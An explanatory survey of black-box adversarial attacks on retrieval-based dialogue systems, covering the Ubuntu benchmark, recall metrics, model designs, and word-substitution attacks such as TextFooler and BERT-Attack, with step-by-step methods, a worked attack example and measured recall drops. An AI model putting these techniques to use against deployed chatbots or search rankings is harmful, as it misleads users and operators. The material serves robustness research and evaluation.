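# Black-box adversarial attacks on retrieval-based dialogue systems

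## How does a retrieval-based dialogue system choose a reply, and how is it scored?

A retrieval-based dialogue system answers a person by picking one reply from a stock of existing ones, whereas a generative system composes its answer word by word. Because people wrote the stored replies, the answers tend to be fluent and informative. *Multi-hop Selector Network for Multi-turn Response Selection in Retrieval-based Chatbots* (Yuan, Lv and colleagues, 2019) names two products built on the method, Microsoft's social chatbot XiaoIce and Alibaba's shopping assistant AliMe Assist. An adversarial attack on such a system deliberately changes the conversation or the candidate replies so that the system chooses the wrong one. The attack is "black-box" when the attacker uses at most the system's outputs and never its parameters. Researchers usually report the damage as a loss of recall, the share of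 conversations in which the system finds the true reply, on a test made from technical-support chat about the Ubuntu operating system.

### From a conversation to a choice

The attacks target response selection, in which the system chooses the best next reply from a given set of candidates. The input is a context U = {u₁, …, uₙ}, which contains the utterances before the reply, including the latest one, and the candidates r₁, …, rₘ. A model assigns each candidate a matching score g(U, r), and the system returns the candidate with the highest score.

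Training fits the parameters of g to triples (U, r, y), where y is 1 if r is a proper reply to U and 0 if it is not. In most of these models g ends in a function that squeezes its value between 0 and 1, and training minimises the cross-entropy

−Σ [ y log g(U, r) + (1 − y) log(1 − g(U, r)) ],

which penalises a low score for a true reply and a high score for a wrong one. This loss treats each pair of context and candidate on its own. The candidates meet only at the end, when the system sorts their scores.

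A working chatbot first has to find candidate replies. *Sequential Matching Network* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple method that adds the five most distinctive keywords from the earlier turns to the latest message, searches an index of past conversations with the result, and uses g to rerank the replies returned. If the search finds no suitable reply, reranking cannot help. In the paper's test of 1,000 conversations, only 667 had a suitable reply among the ten that the index returned. Most benchmarks skip the search and supply a ready-made set of candidates that always contains the true reply.

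### The conversations behind the scores

Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015), in *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, extracted two-person dialogues from public chat-room logs, covering 2004 to 2015, in which Ubuntu users ask strangers for technical help. Up to twenty conversations can run in one room at once. Users usually begin a message with the name of the person they are addressing, so the researchers used these names to separate the conversations. A message that names a recent participant counts as a first response. The algorithm then looks back, at most three minutes, for that participant's most recent message and treats it as the opening question. It gathers the rest of the exchange between the two people and joins consecutive messages from one person into a single utterance. It drops dialogues of fewer than three turns, and those longer than five utterances in which one person did more than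 80% of the talking. About 930,000 dialogues remained, with 7.1 million utterances and an average of 7.7 turns per dialogue.

Cutting these dialogues into examples takes no human labelling, because the true reply is the utterance that came next and the context is what came before it. For training, every utterance from the third onward serves once as the true reply, so a dialogue of ten utterances yields eight examples. For testing, Lowe and colleagues set aside 2% of the dialogues and chose the length of each context at random, so that the test would cover the middle of conversations as well as their ends.

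The wrong candidates, called random negatives, are replies drawn at random from other conversations. In one test example, a user asks about moving some drives and gets the answer "ah not like that". The true reply is "I guess I could just get an enclosure and copy via USB". The random negative is also ordinary Ubuntu chat, but it explains how to list running processes and kill one, which has nothing to do with disks.

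Later researchers mostly used the first version of the corpus, in a copy that replaces numbers, web addresses and file paths with placeholders. Lowe and colleagues warn against comparing scores on this version with scores on the corrected second version. *Multi-Turn Response Selection for Chatbots with Deep Attention Matching Network* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a training set of half a million contexts, each with one true reply and one random negative, which makes 1 million pairs. The test set has 50,000 contexts, each with one true reply and nine random negatives, which makes 500,000 pairs.

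Researchers often use two Chinese corpora alongside it. The Douban Conversation Corpus, from Wu and colleagues, contains open-domain chat from a social network. Its test candidates are replies that a search engine returned for each context, and three people judged whether each reply was suitable. *Modeling Multi-turn Conversation with Deep Utterance Aggregation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the E-commerce Dialogue Corpus, which contains conversations between shoppers and customer-service staff on Taobao. Its wrong candidates are replies that a search engine ranked highly for the last utterance plus five keywords from the context.

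On Ubuntu, nobody checks that the random negatives are wrong. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Logic Unveils Truth, While Disguise Obscures It*, tested this assumption on Douban. They took 200 contexts with five random negatives each and asked five annotators to mark any acceptable replies. A majority of the annotators accepted 3.29% of the replies. Each Ubuntu test context has nine random negatives, so if the same rate held there, and independently for each reply, about a quarter of the ten-candidate sets would contain a second acceptable answer. The true figure is probably lower, because a random line of technical support is less likely to fit another person's problem than a random line of small talk is to fit another chat. Still, some of the choices the test counts as errors will be reasonable.

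### Recall and reciprocal rank

The standard measure is Rₙ@k, recall at position k among n candidates. For one context, with the candidates in order of score and yᵢ equal to 1 if the candidate in place i is a true reply,

Rₙ@k = (y₁ + … + yₖ) / (y₁ + … + yₙ).

When a context has a single true reply, Rn@k is 1 if that reply is among the top k and 0 otherwise, and the reported score is the average over all contexts. On Ubuntu, n is 10, so R10@1 is the share of contexts in which the system ranks the true reply first, while R10@2 and R10@5 are the shares in which it ranks the true reply in the top two and top five. Random guessing would score 10%, 20% and 50%, respectively.

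Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the true reply's rank. Ranking ten candidates at random gives about 0.29. Researchers report MRR mainly for Douban, where a context can have several suitable candidates, in which case the formula uses the highest-ranked one. Recall at 1 is awkward for such contexts because even a perfect model scores only a third when three candidates are suitable.

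Suppose a test has four contexts and a model ranks the true replies 1st, 1st, 2nd and 6th. Two of the four are in first place, so R10@1 is 0.50. Three are in the top two, so R10@2 is 0.75. R10@5 is also 0.75 because the fourth reply is ranked 6th. MRR is (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) / 4, or 0.67. If an attack pushes the second context's true reply from 1st to 2nd place, R10@1 falls to 0.25, a drop of 25 percentage points and a relative drop of 50%. R10@2 stays at 0.75, and MRR falls to 0.54.

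All of these measures depend only on the order of the candidates. An attack that lowers every score by the same amount has no effect on them, but a tiny change to one score can make the system get a context wrong if two candidates had nearly equal scores. Results also depend heavily on the number of candidates. One early model from Lowe and colleagues picked the true reply 87.8% of the time against one random negative, but only 60.4% of the time against nine.

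The format is still in use, although the models it was made for have been replaced. *Enhancing Dialogue Systems with Discourse-Level Understanding Using Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2025) uses the Ubuntu corpus, with one, two or five wrong replies per context. *System X* (2026) reports recall and MRR on a harder task using ABCD, a collection of customer-service dialogues, where the agent's true reply is one of 100 candidates.

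### How the models compare context and reply

A useful baseline is TF-IDF, a formula from document search that requires no training on right and wrong replies. It turns the context and each candidate into a list of word counts, gives more weight to words that are rare in the corpus, and picks the candidate whose list is most similar to that of the context. Lowe and colleagues measured an R10@1 of 41.0% for it, about four times chance. Because TF-IDF relies only on shared words, this result was an early hint that a system can achieve high recall without understanding the dialogue.

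**Dual encoders** came first among the neural models. They turn the context into one vector and the reply into another, and compare only the two finished vectors. In the version from Lowe and colleagues a recurrent network, which processes words in order and updates an internal state as it goes, produces a vector c for the context and, with the same weights, a vector r for the reply. The score is

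g = σ(cᵀMr + b),

where M is a learned matrix, b a learned constant, and σ the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. One can think of Mr as a guess at the context that would have led to this reply, and of the product with c as a check on the guess. A plain recurrent network reached 40.3%, slightly worse than TF-IDF. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that preserve information over longer stretches of text, reached 60.4%. Dual encoders are also cheap to run: as Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey on Response Selection for Retrieval-based Dialogues*, a system can compute the vectors of all its stored replies in advance.

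**Matching networks** compare the reply with the conversation at an earlier stage. Wu and colleagues argued that compressing a whole conversation into one vector loses details needed to choose a reply. Their Sequential Matching Network (SMN) compares the reply with each utterance separately. It builds one grid of similarities between every word of the utterance and every word of the reply, and another between short stretches of their text. A convolutional network, the kind common in image recognition, picks out the areas of high similarity, and a recurrent network combines the results in the order of the conversation. In one example, a user asks how to unzip many rar files at once, and the strongest matches are between "unzip", "rar" and "files" in the question and "command", "extract" and "directory" in the true reply. SMN reached 72.6%.

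Four successors kept this general plan:

- Deep Utterance Aggregation (DUA), the model that Zhang and colleagues published with the E-commerce corpus, attaches the last utterance to every other utterance and to the reply before matching them, on the grounds that the last utterance usually carries the user's intention.
- The Deep Attention Matching Network (DAM) of Zhou and colleagues replaces recurrent networks with attention, which represents each word as a weighted mixture of other words, and matches utterance and reply at several levels from single words up to whole sentences.
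- The Multi-Representation Fusion Network (MRFN) of 2019 combines representations of words, short word sequences and longer passages, and matches context and reply on all of them.
- The Multi-hop Selector Network (MSN) of Yuan and colleagues first rates how relevant each utterance is to the most recent ones, filters out those that fall below a threshold, and matches the reply with the rest.

**Pre-trained language models** go furthest in relating the reply to the context. BERT and ELECTRA, already trained on large amounts of general text, take the context and the reply as one input, with a separator between them, so every layer can relate any word of the reply to any word of the conversation. The network computes a vector x for a marker at the start of the input and uses it to calculate the score g(U, r) = σ(wᵀx + b), where w and b are learned. *Do Response Selection Models Really Know What's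 Next?* (Whang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports 82.0% for BERT and 82.6% for ELECTRA. Another group had measured 80.8% for BERT on the same data, so differences of about a point between models deserve little weight.

BERT on its own was only about two points better than MSN. A larger gain came from post-training, which Whang, Lee and colleagues (2019) proposed in *An Effective Domain Adaptive Post-Training Method for BERT in Response Selection*. Post-training continues BERT's general language training on Ubuntu chat before the model learns to select replies, which helps with technical words that are rare in Wikipedia. In the 2020 experiments, this raised BERT's score to 86.2%, and additional training in putting utterances back in their proper place raised it to 87.5%. Han, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-grained Post-training for Improving Retrieval-based Dialogue Systems*, then cut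 the training dialogues into 12 million short pairs of context and reply. Their model, BERT-FP, learns during post-training to distinguish the true next utterance from another utterance in the same conversation and from a random one, and it reached 91.1%.

Unattacked scores on the Ubuntu test, in percent:

| Model | Family | R10@1 | R10@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | word counts | 41.0 | 54.5 |
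| LSTM (2015) | dual encoder | 60.4 | 74.5 |
| SMN (2016) | matching network | 72.6 | 84.7 |
| DUA (2018) | matching network | 75.2 | 86.8 |
| DAM (2018) | matching network | 76.7 | 87.4 |
| MRFN (2019) | matching network | 78.6 | 88.6 |
| MSN (2019) | matching network | 80.0 | 89.9 |
| BERT | joint input | 82.0 | 90.6 |
| ELECTRA | joint input | 82.6 | 90.8 |
| BERT, post-trained | joint input | 86.2 | 93.5 |
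| BERT-FP (2021) | joint input | 91.1 | 96.2 |
| BERT-FP with TRIGGER (2023) | joint input | 91.7 | 96.6 |
| Dial-MAE (2023) | dual encoder | 91.8 | 96.4 |

The last two rows are the best published results found since. TRIGGER, from Fu and colleagues, keeps BERT-FP's design and changes which wrong replies it trains on. The highest figure, 91.8%, comes from *Dial-MAE* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which uses a dual encoder, the oldest of the three designs and the one that needs the least computation. During post-training, a deliberately weak second network reconstructs the reply from little more than the context vector, with 75% of the reply's words hidden on the Ubuntu data. The first network therefore learns to put into that vector whatever points to the right reply. The second network is then discarded, and the model learns to score the true reply above the other replies in the same training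 batch. Even without the reconstruction step, this kind of training brought a BERT dual encoder to 88.7%, compared with 82.0% for BERT with joint input. Training seems to matter at least as much as how early the model combines context and reply, although the dual encoder also saw more examples because it learned from every utterance of each dialogue.

Progress on the test has slowed. Dial-MAE scores 0.7 points higher than BERT-FP, a difference of 350 of the 50,000 test contexts. It still gets about 4,100 wrong, and some of those must be cases where a reply drawn at random to serve as a wrong answer was in fact reasonable.

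Scores on the other two corpora were much lower at first. MSN reached an R10@1 of 80.0% on Ubuntu, 60.6% on E-commerce and 29.5% on Douban. The Douban score is low partly because a conversation can have multiple correct replies. The E-commerce score may be lower because the wrong candidates resemble the conversation, but the language and subject also differ from Ubuntu's. Dial-MAE has since closed the gap on E-commerce, with 93.0%.

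General-purpose language models can also rank replies. *System X* takes the log-probability a model gives each candidate after the conversation so far and subtracts its log-probability after an empty conversation. The score therefore measures how much the context raises the probability of the reply. Without the subtraction, the ranking would favour stock phrases that fit almost anywhere, such as an offer of further help. In *Real-Time Short-Response Selection for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), however, a model built for reply selection chose short spoken replies more accurately than Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google language model prompted to pick from the same list.

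## What can an attacker change without seeing inside the model?

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each part of the input affects the score. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, consider black-box attacks, which don't require the parameters, more practical because companies usually keep them private. Li, Tao and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Retrieval-Based Dialogue Systems with Adversarial Examples*, used black-box attacks against three response-selection models on the Ubuntu corpus. What a black-box attack can achieve depends on how much of the output the attacker sees and which part of the input they can edit.

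### What the attacker can see

The attacker learns most when every query returns scores. They send a context, get back g(U, r) for each candidate, and can tell that a change is working before the system chooses a different reply. Microsoft's custom question answering service, for example, can return several answers to a query in order of confidence, with scores from 0 to 100. The response selector in version 3 of Rasa, a toolkit for building chatbots, also ranks the replies it did not choose. But these outputs go to the developer's application, and a customer typing into a chat window will often see only the reply.

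Researchers call an attack "hard-label" or "decision-based" if it uses only the system's final choice. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) consider this setting more practical because most real-world interfaces give no confidence scores. It is also harder, because a change that almost works looks the same as one that does nothing. Their attack on text classifiers therefore starts by replacing random words with random synonyms until the model's answer changes, then restores some of the original words. It tries other synonyms at the altered positions until the query budget runs out, guided by how similar and fluent the text remains and how often each position has appeared in successful attempts. Attackers have reason to keep this budget small, since queries cost money and many near-identical messages may give them away. The method beat earlier hard-label attacks on six language models,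 including GPT-4o.

A search engine reveals a little more than a chatbot because it returns an ordered list, though without scores. *PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses such lists to train a substitute model that imitates the target, treating the target's top results as examples of relevant documents. Because the attacker has full access to the substitute, they can use it to calculate which words matter most to a document's ranking. The attack then replaces those words with synonyms and keeps a replacement only if the document moves up the list.

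An attacker who cannot query the system can apply the same edit to every conversation, such as swapping neighbouring words or negating the main verb. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tried both edits on systems that generate their replies. The attacker can also create examples that fool a different model and hope they fool the target too. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Is BERT Really Robust?* with TextFooler, their word-substitution attack, and the results varied by task. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of film reviews altered to fool a convolutional network, close to its 90.9% on unaltered reviews. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, models got between about a third and a half of the transferred examples wrong.

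### What the attacker can change

An attacker can most easily change the wording of the context, because the user writes part of it. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020) warn in *DPAEG* that even a slight typo in a question can stop a question-answering robot from returning the correct answer. The context also includes the system's own earlier replies, which a user normally cannot edit. Someone who controls the software between the user and the system could change either side of the conversation. Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, describe a similar threat to image search, in which an advertising company intercepts a shopper's picture and alters it to promote certain products.

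Attackers can also change whole turns. A user can add irrelevant or repeated messages, but deleting or reordering earlier turns requires control over the stored conversation. Ordinary faults can have the same effect. A message may get lost, or software that separates the conversations in a busy chat room may assign a message to the wrong one.

An attacker needs write access to the stored replies to change the true reply, so only insiders and intruders can carry out this attack. An editor who rewords a standard answer makes the same kind of change without meaning any harm. Researchers use such edits mainly to test whether a model still recognises an answer when it is worded differently.

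Outsiders have a better chance of influencing the wrong candidates. If a system draws its replies from public conversations, anyone who posts in them may be able to plant text in the pool. Similarly, in image search, a seller can alter a picture of their own product so that it appears higher in the results. The PRADA paper of Wu and colleagues compares the attack to web spam, in which people fill pages with text meant to mislead a search engine. Planting a reply does not change the model unless the operator later trains on the same pool. It therefore differs from what Xu and colleagues call poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model by inserting false examples into its training data.

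Changing the context can shift all ten scores in that conversation, while changing a candidate shifts only its own score, but in every conversation for which the system considers it. Making one edited candidate win in many conversations is hard. In the image experiments of Zhou and colleagues, which gave the attacker full access to the model, the strongest changes to a picture of a handwritten digit moved it from the middle of the ranking to the top 2% for a single query. When one altered picture had to serve ten queries, it reached only the top 18% on average.

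### When does an attack succeed?

Suppose a context has one true reply r⁺ and nine wrong candidates r⁻. The margin is

m(U) = g(U, r⁺) − max g(U, r⁻),

the true reply's score minus the highest score of any wrong candidate. While m(U) is positive, the system picks the true reply. The attack succeeds when a change pushes the margin below zero.

Most research on attacking text models concerns classifiers, where an attack succeeds if it changes the label, for instance from "positive review" to "negative review". With two labels, the attacker has to push the correct label's score below a fixed threshold, usually 0.5. In a ranking, the true reply comes first if it outscores every other candidate, so a score of 0.05 can be enough and 0.95 can be too low. The difficulty of an attack therefore depends on the other candidates as well as on the model's confidence in the true reply, and the same edit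 may succeed with one set of nine wrong replies and fail with another.

Demoting the true reply is also easier than promoting a chosen one. To demote it, the attacker needs only one of the nine wrong candidates to overtake it, and any of them will do. To bring a particular candidate to first place, the attacker has to get it past all the others. PRADA expresses this second goal as a sum over the competitors,

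Σ max(0, β − s + sⱼ),

where s is the score of the document the attacker wants to promote, sⱼ is the score of competitor j, and β is a required lead, often set to 1. Each term falls to zero once the promoted document leads that competitor by β. Ranks change only in jumps, whereas this sum shrinks gradually as the document closes in on its competitors, which gives the attacker a direction to follow. The scores in it come from the substitute model, because the real one does not reveal its own.

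Papers also define success differently. PRADA counts any rise in a document's rank. *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog* (Yu and Rieser, 2022) attacks systems that answer questions about an image by ranking 100 candidate answers. It counts an attack as successful when the top answer is no longer the true one. The success rate tends to be higher under the first definition. Reporting recall before and after the attack avoids this problem and also shows how far the true reply fell.

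### How a word-substitution attack works

TextFooler, the attack from Jin and colleagues, needs the model's scores but nothing else about it. It has two steps.

The first step finds the words that matter most to the model. The attack deletes each word in turn, queries the model, and records how far the score of the correct label falls:

I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w).

If the deletion changes the predicted label, the attack also adds the increase in the new label's score. It then sorts the words by I(w) and excludes function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would break the grammar.

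The second step replaces the remaining words, starting with the most important one. For each, the attack

- collects up to 50 words with similar meanings, using word vectors that researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart;
- discards those that are a different part of speech from the original;
- tries each remaining word in the sentence and discards it if a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, rates the new sentence as too different from the old one;
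- queries the target model with the sentences that are left.

If any substitute changes the label, the attack chooses the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word.

TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews averaging 215 words from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words. It needed an average of 1,134 queries per review. The first step, choosing which words to change, contributes a great deal. On a set of shorter reviews, the full attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, but changing the same share of randomly chosen words reduced it only to 68.3%.

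*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps this two-step plan but carries out both steps differently. It measures a word's importance by replacing the word with a blank marker instead of deleting it, so the rest of the sentence stays in place. It then finds substitutes by using a general-purpose BERT model to predict which words fit that position, given the whole sentence. The original word stays in BERT's input at this step, because if the attack hid "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT would have no basis for ranking a word like "cat" above "dog".

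Because the suggestions are based on the whole sentence, they tend to fit it better than those from a fixed list of similar words. When Yu and Rieser ran both attacks on questions about images, TextFooler turned "flat screen" into "loft screen" and replaced the noun "faces" with the verb "confront", where BERT-Attack used "face". BERT-Attack also needed fewer queries than TextFooler on the long film reviews, 454 on average, and reduced accuracy slightly further, to 11.4%. However, BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, since "good" and "bad" fit the same sentences. Li and colleagues filter out antonyms with a dictionary, but only for tasks that judge whether a text is positive or negative.

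Both attacks need some adjustment for response selection. In a two-label classifier whose scores add up to 1, any drop in the correct label's score raises the other's by the same amount, so the attacker only needs to watch one score. The matching scores of ten candidates need not have a fixed total, so deleting a word may lower the true reply's score and its closest rival's equally. An attacker who sees all the scores should therefore rank words by how much deleting them reduces the margin between those two replies.

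In an invented example, a user writes "my laptop does not detect the external drive". The true reply, "is the drive listed when you run fdisk?", scores 0.83, and the strongest wrong candidate, "which laptop model do you have?", scores 0.79, a margin of 0.04. The attacker deletes each word of the message in turn, and the true reply's score falls most, to 0.58, without "drive". That deletion would be enough to make the wrong reply win, but it would also remove what the user was asking about, so the attacker uses it only to find which word matters most. The attacker then replaces "drive" with "disk". The true reply falls to 0.76 while the wrong one, which has nothing to do with drives, stays at 0.79, so the system picks the wrong reply.

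The margin is now −0.03, and the system asks about the laptop model. For this context, R10@1 falls from 1 to 0 and the reciprocal rank falls from 1 to 0.5. R10@2 remains 1 because the true reply is still far ahead of the candidate at 0.41. A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would have labeled the true reply suitable both before and after the change. If the substitution had also lowered the rival's score, to 0.74 for example, the attack would have failed.

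A short message can give the attacker few words to change. Yu and Rieser note that "Is it sunny?" has only one word left to attack if function words must stay the same. Ubuntu contexts often contain several turns of technical description, which gives the attacker more words to choose from.

### When is an attack valid?

An attack reveals a fault only if the system should have coped with the change, and no system can be expected to cope when the question is replaced with nonsense. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists four conditions that an attack may have to meet, depending on its purpose: it should preserve the meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, change few characters, and not look suspicious to a reader. Whether a change looks suspicious depends heavily on the setting. In technical chat, where people type quickly and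 drop words, a clumsy sentence may not stand out.

Word-substitution attacks often fail on the first condition. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that TextFooler's changes preserved a text's meaning. The average was 3.28, below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4. When the researchers tightened the limits on similarity and grammar until the results satisfied human judges, the attack's success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that four common ways of choosing substitutes produce many words that are ungrammatical or alter the meaning, partly because thesaurus-based methods ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021)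 estimates from human judgements of individual substitutions that 96% to 99% of the attacks it analysed do not preserve meaning.

The attacks' inventors had reported better results from their own checks. People gave 92% of TextFooler's altered film reviews the same label as the originals. But a review can stay negative even if some of its details change, so preserving the label is a weaker requirement than preserving the meaning. Details matter more when judging whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, Li and colleagues found that human accuracy fell from 90% on the original texts to 70% on those altered by BERT-Attack. Choosing a reply seems closer to this second task. In Ubuntu chat, "mount", "kill" and "shell" are technical terms, and replacing any of them with an everyday synonym would force a helper to guess what the user meant.

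An attacker's edits can preserve the meaning of the input or change it. Niu and Bansal distinguish two kinds of failure. **Over-sensitivity** means the model changes its choice although the meaning has stayed the same. They test for it by dropping function words, introducing small grammatical errors, or paraphrasing "She bought a bike" as "She purchased a bicycle", among other edits. **Over-stability** means the model keeps its choice although the meaning has changed. They test for it by negating the main verb, as in "I don't want some coffee", or replacing a word with its opposite, such as "install" with "uninstall". A model that scores well on one test may do badly on the other. For example, a model that ignored the context entirely would never be over-sensitive, but it would be over-stable.

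Over-stability is harder to establish when a system can only choose from a fixed list of replies. Niu and Bansal studied models that write their own replies. They accept that an altered message may no longer make a sensible request, and ask only that the model respond differently, if necessary by apologising that it cannot help. A response-selection model can do this only if such a reply is among its candidates. On the Ubuntu test, the nine wrong replies come from unrelated conversations, so the old reply may still be the best of the ten after the meaning has changed. For example, advice to open the package manager suits someone who wants to uninstall a program as well as someone who wants to install it. A fairer test would add a candidate that fits the new meaning, or at least check whether the old reply's score falls.

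Over-sensitivity has a related problem, because several replies can suit the same message. Yu and Rieser point out that "yes", "yep" and "yeah" may all be among the candidates, and that switching between them counts as an error under recall at 1. In one of their examples, replacing "pets" with "animals" in a question about a photo changed the system's answer from "No pets or people" to "No". This counts as a successful attack, although the user would have learned much the same thing. Yu and Rieser therefore also report a measure that, unlike the standard Ubuntu test, gives partial credit for answers that people judged relevant.

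The surrounding conversation also affects whether two words are interchangeable. People rated "Is the fireplace lit?" and "Is the furnace lit?" as less similar when they could see the picture of a living room that the question was about. Yu and Rieser also asked people whether the original answer was still correct for the changed question. By majority vote, the answer was still correct in 86.4% of cases and no longer correct in 8.1%. In the rest, people were unsure.

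The judges' checks depend on what the attacker changed. If the attacker edited the context, the true reply must still be the best of the ten, so the judges need to see all ten. A reworded true reply must still answer the question. A planted candidate must be wrong, which is less certain the more it resembles a good answer. If the attacker removed a turn, the judges must decide whether a person could still pick the true reply without it.

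## How much do word-substitution attacks reduce recall?

Most of the evidence comes from two studies with very different results. In 2019 Li and colleagues reduced recall on the Ubuntu corpus by 38.3, 45.0 and 31.5 in three response-selection models. Yu and Rieser replaced about one word per question in a task with 100 candidate answers. This lowered R@1, the share of questions for which a model ranks the true answer first, by 4.8 to 10.5 percentage points across their ten models.

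### The attack on the Ubuntu corpus

In their abstract, Li and colleagues call the three models "representative" but do not name them. They report a reduction in R without stating how many candidates there were, how many top places count, or whether the reduction is in percentage points or relative. The attacks may not have substituted words at all, since the abstract does not specify which part of the input they changed, how they chose the changes, what limits they observed or whether people checked the results.

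The meaning of a reported drop depends on whether it is absolute or relative, and on the recall cutoff. If a model starts at 80%, a drop of 38.3 percentage points leaves 41.7%, while a relative drop of 38.3% leaves 49.4%. A 45-point drop from 80% under R10@1, where chance is 10%, would leave a model far above chance, but the same drop from 90% under R10@5, where chance is 50%, would leave it slightly below. The three figures also can't be used to rank the models by robustness, because a model that starts higher has more recall to lose.

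The figures indicate that a black-box attack can badly damage response selection on Ubuntu. By comparison, three years of design work, from SMN to MSN, raised R10@1 by 7.4 points. Only research on visual dialogue shows how the damage depends on the model, the choice of word and the limits on the change.

### Ten models that answer questions about a picture

In visual dialogue, a system receives a captioned picture, earlier questions and answers about it, and a new question. It ranks 100 candidate answers, so the task is response selection with a picture added to the context. Yu and Rieser attacked ten models trained on 123,287 such dialogues, using the 2,064 dialogues of the validation set.

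TextFooler and BERT-Attack both used the same checks on function words, part of speech and sentence similarity, with a minimum similarity of 0.5. Each attack tried the most similar substitutes first and stopped once the true answer was no longer ranked top.

Five of the models belong to the MCA family and differ in their inputs and how they combine them. The others are RvA, which repeatedly refines its representation of the image; P1 and P1+P2, which draw on causal inference; and SGL, a graph-based model, with and without knowledge transferred from another model (KT). The table gives R@1 in percent, with the relative drop in brackets.

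| Model | Reads, besides the question | Before | After BERT-Attack | After TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCA-I | picture | 46.6 | 38.2 (−18.0%) | 36.1 (−22.5%) |
| MCA-H | history | 45.9 | 40.0 (−12.9%) | 39.1 (−14.8%) |
| MCA-I-HGQ | both | 50.8 | 45.6 (−10.2%) | 44.2 (−13.0%) |
| MCA-I-VGH | both | 48.6 | 43.3 (−10.9%) | 41.5 (−14.6%) |
| MCA-I-H | both | 50.0 | 45.2 (−9.6%) | 43.1 (−13.8%) |
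| RvA | both | 49.9 | 43.9 (−12.0%) | 43.6 (−12.6%) |
| P1 | picture | 48.8 | 43.5 (−10.9%) | 42.6 (−12.7%) |
| P1+P2 | both | 41.9 | 37.1 (−11.5%) | 35.8 (−14.6%) |
| SGL | both | 49.1 | 43.9 (−10.6%) | 43.1 (−12.2%) |
| SGL+KT | both | 48.7 | 42.6 (−12.5%) | 41.6 (−14.6%) |

TextFooler lowered R@1 more than BERT-Attack in every model, but it needed about 20 queries per question, compared with about 5 for BERT-Attack. Both changed roughly 17% of the words, or about one word per question, since the average question has 6.2 words.

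These drops are much smaller than the drop TextFooler caused in BERT's performance on long film reviews, where it changed about 13 words per review. A question like "What color is the house?" has only two content words to replace.

R@1 also understates the damage to the rest of the ranking. Under BERT-Attack, the share of questions for which MCA-I-H ranked the true answer in its top five (R@5) fell 11.9 points, from 81.4% to 69.5%, more than twice its 4.8-point drop in R@1. An answer that falls from first place to below fifth counts as a loss on both measures, so the larger drop in R@5 suggests that the attack also pushed true answers ranked second to fifth out of the top five. BERT-Attack reduced R@5 more than TextFooler did in eight of the ten models, so which attack looks stronger can depend on the cutoff.

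Some of the answers that replaced the true one were nearly as good. For MCA-I-H under BERT-Attack, NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives partial credit for other relevant answers, fell by a relative 8.4%, while mean reciprocal rank, which counts only the true answer, fell by 14.4%. But some changes were serious. Replacing "woman" with "girl" in a question about whether a mannequin was a woman changed the model's answer from "No" to "Yes".

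### Does the conversation protect the model?

Yu and Rieser conclude that using the dialogue history makes a model more robust. The best support is a comparison of two models from the same family. TextFooler reduced R@1 by 22.5% for MCA-I, which uses only the picture and the question, and by 13.8% for MCA-I-H, which also uses the history. The history may help because earlier turns can still point to the right answer when a substituted word in the question is misleading.

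P1 doesn't fit this explanation, because it also lacks the history but lost only 12.7%, less than several models that use it. P1+P2, which uses the history, lost 14.6%. The history therefore seems to help within the MCA family, but other factors must also affect how robust a model is.

The researchers also attacked the history, including the caption. This hardly ever changed the top answer, so they counted an attack as successful if it lowered the probability of the true answer. They measured the model's uncertainty with perplexity, which rises as the model becomes less sure. Perplexity rose most in MCA-H, which does not use the picture, from 53.2 to 60.0. In MCA-I-H it rose from 49.5 to 51.9, and in two models it did not change. One of these, MCA-I-VGH, was unaffected because it reads only one round of the history. The attack on MCA-I-H targeted a word in the caption 44.9% of the time, although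 the caption is a single sentence among many turns.

A model may resist attacks on the dialogue history because it combines evidence from many turns, so that no single word decides the answer, or because it barely uses the history at all. Earlier research on visual dialogue found that the history contributes little to accuracy, which favours the second explanation for at least some models. It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for Ubuntu. Many questions about a picture make sense alone, but the latest message in a support chat may be just "yes, tried that", which can't be understood without the earlier turns.

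### How much does the search for the right word add?

An attack that selects words by a strategy should reduce recall more than one that selects them at random. Otherwise, its result shows mainly that the model is sensitive to any rewording. Yu and Rieser compared BERT-Attack with random word selection on MCA-I-H and also varied the constraints on substitutes. The standard attack excludes function words, matches the part of speech and requires a similarity of 0.5.

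| Version of the attack | Relative drop in R@1 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 9.6% |
| Random word instead of the most important one | 7.6% |
| Function words allowed | 12.6% |
| No check on part of speech or similarity | 11.6% |
| Similarity of at least 0.1 | 10.8% |
| Similarity of at least 0.7 | 6.0% |
| Standard, with a grammar check added | 9.2% |

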